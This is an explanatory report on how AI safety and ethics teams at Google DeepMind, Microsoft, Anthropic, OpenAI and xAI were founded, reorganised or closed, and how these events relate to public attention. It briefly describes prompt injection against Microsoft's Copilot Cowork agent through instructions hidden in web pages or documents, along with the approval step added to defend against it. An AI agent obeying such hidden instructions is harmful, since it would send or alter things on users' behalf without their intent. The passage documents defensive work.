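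OpenAI made a similar argument for closer ties with product work when it dissolved Superalignment in 2024. DeepMind's team kept its separate identity and some of its long-term research, including work on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a less capable judge can find the truth. The team therefore seems to have taken on a second role while keeping its first. However, Shah and Farquhar were describing their own team in a post that accompanied job advertisements, so they had a reason to emphasise its influence.

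### Google's missing commitments and a resignation

Critics pointed out in 2024 that Google's safety framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, explaining that the science was at an early stage and that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done". They said their tests of Gemini 1.5 were good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence, and that they were proud of how openly they reported such tests. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. A written commitment might not have prevented this, but the team could have cited it.

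Google later strengthened the framework by setting out more clearly which safeguards it expected at each level of danger and adding a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say no other company's framework had at the time. It also published a full assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The work has spread from a few researchers to "a huge number of teams across Google", which makes it harder for the company to abandon but also means that the alignment team no longer controls much of it.

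Google DeepMind reorganised in August 2026. Demis Hassabis became chair instead of chief executive, and the responsibility team moved to global affairs. The alignment researchers had worked with the responsibility team but were a separate group. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July, before either change, so their account does not show whether their team has the same support under the new leadership.

Alex Turner, whom Shah and colleagues listed among the team's researchers in 2024, had already resigned, in June 2026, over a contract between Google and the Pentagon. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, he told the New York City Council under subpoena on 5 October that the contract had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Before Google signed it, he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight measures.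 Hassabis passed them to Dafoe and another policy executive, Owen Larter, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it. Google signed while they waited."

This is Turner's account, and the contract was not the kind of decision the team prepares for, such as a model release. Still, Turner had access to the chief executive, and Dafoe had been one of the team's leaders two years earlier. Neither connection slowed the contract. The staff petition against Project Maven succeeded in 2018, so public embarrassment and the number of people objecting may influence such decisions more than an expert's advice does.

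### Microsoft's committee, red team and office

Microsoft spread its work among several bodies. Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), an internal advisory body, dates from 2017. Its contributors also publish research, as Microsoft Research's *Advancing human-centered AI* shows. The AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, followed in 2018. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) calls it the first red team in the industry to specialise in AI. The Office of Responsible AI opened in 2019 to write the company's rules and review its riskiest projects. Natasha Crampton, who led the office in 2023, was still the company's chief responsible AI officer in September 2026.

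All three bodies survived the winter of 2022 to 2023, when Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team. Crampton defended the closure in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that no single team or discipline could do the job, and that Microsoft had first invested in safety staff for the service through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. She compared the arrangement to how Microsoft handles privacy and security, where a central office sets requirements and trained people in each product group apply them.

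The office may also have survived because engineering executives could not dissolve it, although they could dissolve Ethics and Society. That team belonged to the AI engineering organisation, whose managers were under heavy pressure to release OpenAI's models. Crampton reported to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who was outside that organisation and had spent years promising governments that the company would use AI responsibly.

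Smith, however, shares control with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. They jointly chair the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the whole programme. Scott had been one of the executives behind that pressure, according to Platformer. The council therefore includes someone who can slow a product down but has strong reasons not to.

Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew after the closure. In May 2023 nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of the year there were more than 400, over half of them full time. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) noted that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, so some of the growth may have come from giving people new duties. Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that even if the total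 amounted to 300 full-time jobs, it would be at most about 4 percent of the company's AI workforce.

### What Microsoft's reviewers do

The office reviews a project as a "Sensitive Use" if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get care first would qualify. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. The Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, up by half from 2024.

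Microsoft now depends on these people in ways that have little to do with its reputation. Nearly 30 percent of the latest Sensitive Use cases were systems that staff were building for particular customers, often in health care or finance, who want assurance that they can use the product lawfully. The company has also analysed more than 100 existing and proposed AI laws and must produce documents for regulators in Europe and California. It kept the promise it made at the Seoul summit by publishing its own safety framework in February 2025, apparently after governments had lost interest in safety.

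These figures are limited because they only count reviews. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products in the same year, or about ten every working day. To handle that volume, employees answer a few factual questions about a project and software assigns it the relevant requirements. This may be the only practical way to cover a company of Microsoft's size. It could also be decoupling, where a formal process has little effect on actual practice, and we can't tell which from the number of completed reviews.

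Microsoft admitted in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India in 2022, before getting the required approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The board was separate from Crampton's office, but all of Microsoft's internal bodies were in place when the test took place, and evidently none of them prevented it.

### Anthropic's founding and its research groups

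Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that began as a safety project. A group of OpenAI employees left to found it in 2021, promising what Global News calls "a more safety-centric approach." Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's early safety work, became chief executive. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, was also a founder and started the company's interpretability group. They founded Anthropic almost two years before ChatGPT made AI daily news, so their convictions explain the decision much better than public attention does.

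Anthropic has since built an alignment science group, which Leike joined in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and a Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Its safeguards staff build and improve the systems that prevent misuse. The size of Anthropic's safety effort is harder to measure than that of a single team at Google, because the founders meant safety to be the purpose of the whole company.

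Anthropic's safety groups have never faced closure the way Google's and Microsoft's ethics teams did, because Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract customers and recruit researchers, and disbanding its alignment group would hurt both efforts. The more realistic danger is that the company keeps the groups' names and staff but relaxes the rules that require it to act on their findings. The best place to look for such changes is Anthropic's safety framework.

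### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a comparable document. Anthropic promised to introduce a specified set of safeguards if a model reached a specified level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones, while Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

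The framework also created a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company kept these promises. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was the first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Under the version published that month, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. This gave the officer authority over releases, which the head of Preparedness at OpenAI never had. But Kaplan was also partly responsible for making Anthropic's models more capable, so the arrangement depended on his willingness to delay his colleagues' work.

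Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since protecting a model from the people who run it is extremely difficult. But a requirement constrains a company less than it appears to if the company can revise it days before it takes effect.

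### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. Four date from the first twenty months and five from February to July 2026. The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now distinguishes between the measures it will take whatever its competitors do and the measures it thinks would be adequate if the whole industry took them. The strictest safeguards had been conditions for Anthropic's own progress but became recommendations to the whole industry. The company also began publishing a safety roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though the models Anthropic had in February did not yet require such a review.

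As Anthropic (2026) explained, three problems had made the original plan unworkable:

- **Uncertain thresholds:** its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.
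- **Politics:** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act. Instead, policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

The political reason is unusually relevant to public attention. The company openly cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for relaxing a commitment, whereas no executive at Google, Microsoft or OpenAI is known to have said that a safety team closed because politicians had lost interest. The company kept its safety groups but reduced what it had promised to do with their results.

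Anthropic argued that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, and that admitting the problem was more honest. That is a fair point, and the new risk reports give outsiders more to examine than before. The objection is that an advance promise is valuable because it binds a company when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept the original pledge. Anthropic also credited the old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards by requiring them for model launches, and targets that the company grades itself may create less pressure.

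### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned about two weeks before the rewrite, warning that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioterrorism and other connected crises. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted his complaint of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". 10News' *AI safety shake-up* treated his departure and that of OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig the same week as a sign that commercial pressure might be winning.

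Sharma's letter only partly supports that reading. He wrote that he had achieved what he had hoped to at Anthropic, was proud of it, and wanted to write and study poetry. He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which is a serious remark from someone who ran a safety team. But he did not point to a launch that Anthropic should have stopped, and there is no evidence that he left because of the coming rewrite.

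Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and PBS (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that he had left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to accuse him of seeking money. Anthropic answered in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that it had always been open about the risks, and cited its tests and its scaling policy.

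Coxon testified to the New York City Council on the same day as Turner. He said that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and people "do not check it that carefully anymore". Unlike Turner, who described a dispute involving a particular safety team, Coxon described the industry as a whole. His testimony is therefore relevant to whether Anthropic develops AI carefully enough, but it is weak evidence of how much influence the company's alignment or red-team staff have.

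Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who still works at Anthropic, agreed that he and others worried about AI killing everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). So Anthropic evidently doesn't stop its safety staff from voicing alarm in public, even while it prepares to sell shares. His comments don't show whether that alarm changes what the company builds.

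### Changed products and delayed releases

There are several documented cases in which safety work at these companies affected a product.

| Company and date | What changed | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2022 | Announced the withdrawal of features that claimed to read emotions from faces | None, as they were already on sale |
| Anthropic, 2022 to 2023 | Used the first version of Claude for research before releasing it | Delay of most of a year |
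| Anthropic, May 2025 | Added filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| Microsoft, autumn 2025 | Made its image generator MAI-Image-1 block more pictures that might show children | Unclear |
| Microsoft, March to June 2026 | Required its office agent, Copilot Cowork, to get permission before sending or changing anything | Limited release about three months before the general one |
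| Google, by July 2026 | Added detectors of misuse to Gemini | Unclear |

The first Claude is the clearest example of a delayed release. Anthropic had a version in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, explaining that it had put safety research first and had not wanted to speed up the AI race. The delay let ChatGPT reach the public first. But Anthropic's founders made this choice when the company was young and had no large product to protect, and before it had a safety framework. The delay shows how strong their convictions were in 2022, but it is weaker evidence of what a safety team could achieve there now.

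The filters Anthropic added in May 2025 are better evidence that a framework can change a product. One program checks the user's requests and another checks the model's responses, and they block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic was not sure whether its model had passed the danger threshold but added the filters as a precaution. Sharma, the researcher who later complained about pressure, was the first author of a paper on this method that January, and the company put that work to use.

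Microsoft gave up some business, though probably not much, by withdrawing its emotion features. It withdrew them because it doubted whether anyone can reliably infer emotions from a face, and it announced the decision together with a new edition of the standard that Crampton's office maintains. The announcement came months before ChatGPT, when Microsoft was under less pressure to release AI products quickly.

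Copilot Cowork is a more recent case and harder to interpret. The agent can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses and red teams identified the risk that somebody could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or alters anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft presents the limited release that came first as a safety measure, but software companies often try products on a small group just to find faults, so the three months can't all count as a delay for safety.

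A child safety review led to the change to MAI-Image-1. Testers noticed that a request such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though nobody had asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. The people who built the product did much of this testing themselves, as Microsoft intended when it moved ethics work into product groups. This is a good result for that policy, but it doesn't show that the central office can overrule anyone.

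At Google, the alignment team's interpretability researchers helped develop probes, small programs that look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity while the model is working. Installing them was difficult because they affect many parts of the system that runs Gemini. Shah and Farquhar credit the safety framework with getting Google to start early enough. If they are right, even a framework without commitments was useful, because it led the company to plan for a danger before it arrived.

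Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. They are likely to advertise a new safeguard but may keep quiet about a postponed launch, since investors and rivals would want to know the reason. There could be more delays than the table shows. Most of the known changes let the company keep selling the product in a safer form, which is usually what everyone involved wants. These changes don't show what Google, Microsoft or Anthropic would do today if a safety team concluded that a finished, valuable model should not be released.

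## Do foundings and closures line up with attention?

In the cases described so far, Facebook announced a team within weeks of a scandal, but Microsoft and Twitch closed theirs during the surge of interest in early 2023. Comparing all the teams with known founding or closing dates might reveal an overall pattern, but that requires a way to measure attention.

### Published measures of attention

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The count covers every subject, including national security and defence, which account for 74 witnesses since 2017. It therefore measures how much Congress discusses AI, not how worried Congress is about it. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13 to 37 percent over the same period, so some of this attention comes from the companies that may be reacting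 to it.

A broader measure of attention is how often AI is mentioned in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. OpenAI dissolved two safety teams in 2024, so those closures did not follow a general drop in legislators' interest. But the count also includes mentions by politicians calling for less regulation, and the US federal government moved toward less regulation in 2025.

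*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calculated the share of news articles that discussed AI each year from 1986 to 2016. Paid online raters judged how relevant paragraphs were to AI, which excluded articles that mentioned it only in passing. The share was lowest in 1995 and began climbing steeply in late 2009, about five years before the alarm over *Superintelligence*. The alarm was therefore as much a change in what the coverage discussed as in how much coverage there was.

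Two other studies help date changes in press coverage of AI. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) cites research that found the American press paying more attention to AI ethics from 2018 on, although the topic remained niche. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to label the kind of situation each passage describes. Warnings made up a much larger share of coverage after ChatGPT's release, and writers more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones.

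The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the closest thing to a monthly index of AI harm in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could have; and unrelated news. The monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, against a six-month average of 326, according to AI News.

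This index also has problems. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events. It also notes that incidents get more coverage than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news. A company executive who reads about AI every day may therefore see more reports of harm and still form a more positive view of AI.

Totals can also hide opposite trends. Time reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, while harm from people's conversations with chatbots increased. This fits the idea that attention to the work of ethics teams fades independently of attention to other AI issues, but the 2025 decrease came too late to explain the closures of 2022 and 2023.

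### The teams and their dates

None of these measures covers 2014 to 2026 month by month, so the peaks used here are partly a matter of judgement:

- **January 2015:** the first open letter from the Future of Life Institute.
- **April 2018:** Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before Congress, during the protest against Project Maven.
- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru's exit from Google.
- **May 2023:** Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction.
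- **September 2025:** letters from attorneys general and senators about chatbots and teenagers.
- **January 2026:** the OECD monitor's peak, during a scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reported that Coxon's post about it drew 159 million views.

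The table measures each lag from the latest peak before the event, since a later peak can't have caused it. A dash means the date is unknown, too vague to use, or not applicable. The table omits Anthropic's research groups, whose founding dates are unclear, and committees such as ATEAC.

| Team | Founded | Ended | Lifetime | Months from peak to founding | Months from peak to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
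| DeepMind, technical safety | About 2016 | Still running | About 10 years | 12 to 23 (Jan 2015) | – |
| DeepMind, Ethics & Society | Oct 2017 | – | – | 33 (Jan 2015) | – |
| Google, Ethical AI | Late 2017 | – | – | About 34 (Jan 2015) | – |
| Facebook, bias team | May 2018 | – | – | 1 (Apr 2018) | – |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | 2018 | Jan 2024 | 5 to 6 years | – | 8 (May 2023) |
| Microsoft, AI Red Team | 2018 | Still running | About 8 years | – | – |
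| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Still running | About 7 years | 9 to 20 (Apr 2018) | – |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | – | Sept 2022 | – | – | 21 (Dec 2020) |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | – | Nov 2022 | – | – | 23 (Dec 2020) |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | By 2020 | Mar 2023 | At least 2 years | – | 27 (Dec 2020) |
| Twitch, responsible AI | 2022 | Mar 2023 | About 1 year | 13 to 24 (Dec 2020) | 27 (Dec 2020) |
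| Meta, Responsible AI | – | Nov 2023 | – | – | 6 (May 2023) |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | 2 (May 2023) | 12 (May 2023) |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | – | Oct 2024 | – | – | 17 (May 2023) |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Sept 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | 16 (May 2023) | About 1 (Jan 2026) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Oct 2023 | July 2026 (disputed) | 33 months | 5 (May 2023) | 6 (Jan 2026) |

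Lifetimes varied widely, and teams founded close to a peak in attention did not clearly close sooner than the others. Superalignment and Preparedness, both founded near a peak, lasted ten months and almost three years. Twitch's team and Mission Alignment both began more than a year after a peak and closed within about a year and a half.

### A rough test against chance

The following calculation is an illustration based on the table, not a published result. It counts the month of each peak and the next five months as a window of high attention. If the attention explanation is right, foundings should cluster inside these windows and closures in the year after them.

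Two of the windows overlap and the last is unfinished, so together they cover 37 of the 155 months from January 2014 to November 2026, or 24 percent. The years of fading attention that follow them cover another 50 months, or 32 percent, excluding months that fall in a new window. If foundings and closures happened at random, about 24 percent of them would fall in the windows and about 32 percent in the years of fading attention.

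Nine of the eleven foundings can be placed inside or outside a window. The other two, Google's Responsible Innovation and Microsoft's AI Red Team, are dated only to 2018, and the window covers half of that year.

| Events | Period | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 foundings | Six months starting with a peak | 3 | 2.1 |
| 10 closures | Six months starting with a peak | 1 | 2.4 |
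| 10 closures | The twelve months after that | 5 | 3.2 |

All three results support the attention explanation, but only weakly. By chance, three or more of the nine foundings would fall in the windows about 37 percent of the time, and five or more closures would fall in the years of fading attention about 19 percent of the time. If both of the uncertain teams from 2018 started inside the window, the total would be five of eleven foundings, which would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time.

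This test may also be too strict, because companies had few safety teams to close in 2014 and the first closure in the table came in September 2022. Counting from that month raises the number of closures expected in the windows to 3.7 and lowers the number expected in the fading years to 2.7. This makes the observed counts, one in the windows and five in the fading years, more striking.

But the result depends heavily on the date chosen for the peak of the 2023 wave. November, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, would be just as reasonable. With a November peak, the windows contain one founding instead of three, and three closures instead of one. The fading years then contain three closures, almost exactly the number expected by chance. The congressional count is annual, so it can't be used to determine which month is right.

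Four of the five closures in the fading years also followed that peak. Three of those four were at Google and OpenAI, which were competing with each other, so they are not independent. The test effectively covers one wave of attention followed by several closures, and almost any explanation that applies to 2024 would fit equally well.

### Biases in the record

Errors in the list of teams may matter more than the arithmetic. Every closure in the table can be dated to within a month or two, but five of the ten closed teams have no firm founding date. Reporters seem to notice teams when they close. Google DeepMind's alignment team was growing fast when worry about closures was at its height, and outsiders know this mainly because its own members wrote about it. A count of foundings and closures leaves out this kind of growth, even when a company adds twenty people to an existing team.

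This bias makes these companies' safety efforts look more fragile than they are. It could also distort the timing, because newspapers are more likely to investigate a reorganisation when AI safety is already in the news. A small team that closed in 2016 or 2019 could have left no public record.

Journalists also differ on what counts as a closure. Stan called OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 the latest in a long line of "safety exits and team disbandments", although it did not end a named team. The table leaves out the merger but includes Preparedness, which OpenAI says it did not disband, and Mission Alignment, which was barely a safety team. Without those two, the table would have eight closures, none inside a window and four in the fading years.

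### Named teams and total effort

Headcounts are a useful check because a company could close every team in the table and still employ more safety staff than before. The best-known recent count comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), where she called it "a rough estimate". Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees.

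Mentat points out that Olson's method is undisclosed and that the column doesn't define "safety". Alignment research, trying to break a model's safeguards, policing abuse, and policy work are different jobs, and the total could change a great deal depending on which are included. A single count also can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of about thirteen, mostly because they cover different groups of people. Mentat puts the total at roughly 200, the same as Zico Kolter's broad count in court that spring. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of the company's long-term safety researchers was about 16. A 2025 count of the whole field listed 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people in governance at OpenAI.

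That count of the field, which includes universities and non-profits as well as companies, rose from about 400 full-time people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers roughly doubled, from 300 to 600, in the years when most of the teams in the table closed. Part of the increase comes from finding organisations that the earlier count missed. The count also covers mainly organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out people who do such research elsewhere under another name. Even so, the field evidently did not shrink as named teams closed.

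A company's safety staff can grow while its share of all employees falls. One reader of the count noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If its safety staff had doubled over those years, their share of the company would have fallen to a fifth of what it was.

Companies could easily clear up much of this, but they mostly don't. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) surveyed them on how many researchers and engineers worked on each safety team, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai reported at least ten people. OpenAI's list included Preparedness and named Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders. OpenAI's July reorganisations made both details out of date within two months of the index's cut-off for evidence.

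#### Publications

Research output is another measure of effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, making AI more capable, or something else, then fitted a curve over time to the share of each company's output that was about safety.

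Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. If the measure is right, OpenAI was publishing proportionally more safety research while dissolving its best-known safety teams. That would support OpenAI's claim that the work continued elsewhere in the company.

This measure alone is too weak to support that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average only about six a year, and titles don't show how many people or chips a project used. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many alignment results on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main models, which lowers its safety share.

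The most damaging objection was that leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Because that work is missing from the count, safety probably makes up a much larger share of the research they publish than of the research they do. Finke, who had already said the measurement had only a dubious link to what it was meant to measure, agreed to prepare a second version.

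#### Job advertisements

Hiring shows where a company plans to grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined job openings at leading AI companies in early March 2026. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that sales and related work made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent. Research of every kind made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

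The data include no separate figure for safety jobs, some of which would fall under engineering or policy instead of research. An advertisement may also lead to ten hires or none. The data therefore can't show that either company was cutting safety work, but they show both companies growing fastest in selling their products. The number of safety staff could keep rising while they became a smaller part of each company, with less influence over its decisions.

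### xAI and the Grok scandal

Most of the companies in the table already had some safety staff when public attention arrived. xAI had almost none, and Mentat cites reports of two or three people. xAI's case therefore lets us see whether heavy attention leads a company without a safety team to create one.

Grok drew heavy attention after an update in late December 2025, when people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children and spread them on X, Musk's social network. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an estimate from Virginia's lawsuit that Grok generated three million sexualised images in ten days, including about 23,000 that depicted children. The total works out to about 12,500 images an hour. Time reported a lower estimate of 6,700 an hour, which is still far too many for a handful of people to review.

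xAI promised to improve, and there is little sign that it built a safety team to do so. In June International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found such images still on the platform. The same week, iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) covered a lawsuit by an engineer who says the company dismissed him for raising concerns about Grok's safety.

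In July the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which had fallen from fourth to seventh place among the companies the institute grades. xAI had not answered the institute's survey, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it could have missed a small or new team. xAI had a safety framework, but according to the institute, no procedure connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release. This is close to decoupling, except that xAI also maintained little of the visible structure.

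Facebook announced its bias team within weeks of the peak in 2018, so xAI's inaction needs explaining. Facebook had already spent more than a year adding staff in response to criticism, whereas Musk had dismissed almost all of Twitter's ethics team in 2022, before the network became X. O'Shei argues that xAI removed safeguards to make Grok seem rebellious beside its competitors. If that is right, a prominent safety team would have made the product less appealing, and xAI had already accepted bad publicity as a consequence of its approach.

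The lawsuits came after the publicity. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. New Mexico then sued the companies and Musk personally, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 1 December 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

SpaceX has meanwhile laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The report doesn't link the layoffs to safety, but they show that xAI had employed at least twenty times as many people to build the tool as it reportedly had working on safety across the whole company.

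## What protects a team when attention fades

Companies have closed safety teams whether or not the press was watching, so publicity alone is poor protection. Since 2019 researchers have interviewed people who do this work, mostly ethics staff in the United States, about what strengthens or weakens their influence. Their answers suggest protections to compare with what happened to particular teams.

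### What ethics staff say about their jobs

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) combined fieldwork with interviews of 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most of these "ethics owners", as the paper calls them, led teams or had some formal responsibility for ethics. Nearly all of them named outside pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. This is some of the most direct evidence that public attention creates ethics jobs, but it reflects what employees believed about their employers' motives soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when outside pressure was on people's minds.

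The same people explained why such jobs are insecure. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". That argument persuades executives less once they have forgotten the last scandal. The annual reviews that decide pay and promotion rewarded launches, revenue and clicks, and ethics owners struggled to get any measure of ethics added to them. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry's older commitments, including its faith in markets and in technical solutions, might absorb the new work.

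Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked more closely at daily work. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Many others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews revealed three obstacles:

- **Launches:** a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product.
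- **Metrics:** an intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful content alone than by limiting its spread. He never saw evidence strong enough.
- **Reorganisations:** the same intern had three bosses in three months, and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried.

Ethics staff depended on personal contacts because they had little formal authority, so a reorganisation could do them unusual damage. An ethics specialist transferred to another team, as happened at Microsoft and Meta, still has a job but may lose the relationships that made the work possible.

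Ali and colleagues also found that the risk of objecting fell on individuals. Without a required review, whoever noticed a problem had to decide whether to raise it and risk damaging their career. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to become its whistleblower, with no protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's exit from Google. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken, which OpenAI disputes.

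*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is the most detailed study of influence over products. It draws on interviews with 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023, during the layoffs. Some participants had already lost their jobs, and others lost them after the interview. One participant said that a team's work "really can be wiped out overnight".

Some teams had nevertheless made themselves part of the company's routine. They began with optional reviews and had to persuade colleagues to take part by "banging on virtual doors." Later, with executives' support, the reviews became a required step before release, alongside privacy and security checks, so product teams had to think about possible harm in advance. Even so, a scientist at a company with well-defined procedures recalled being told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" before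 a major launch.

Product teams were most receptive to arguments that a law required the change, that it would improve the product, or that it would end a crisis. During a crisis, ethics staff could alter products in ways their colleagues would normally resist. This power was temporary, but some of the changes lasted. One engineer built a way to sort sensitive content during periods of public unrest, and it later led to a broader project. Teams may therefore benefit most from public attention by using it to establish something permanent, such as a compulsory review.

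Protection through legal compliance narrows a team's work to what Ahlawat and colleagues called "minimum viable ethics". One manager said that if fairness would hurt a product and there was no legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another participant's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users but had shifted towards legal compliance, and now served the company more than its users.

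These studies provide little evidence about alignment teams, whose research may have no connection with a current product. They also depend on people being willing to talk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later avoided the second problem by examining documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while Microsoft and two smaller developers scored 25 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. A company may do more than its framework describes, but it can more easily drop an unwritten arrangement without being noticed.

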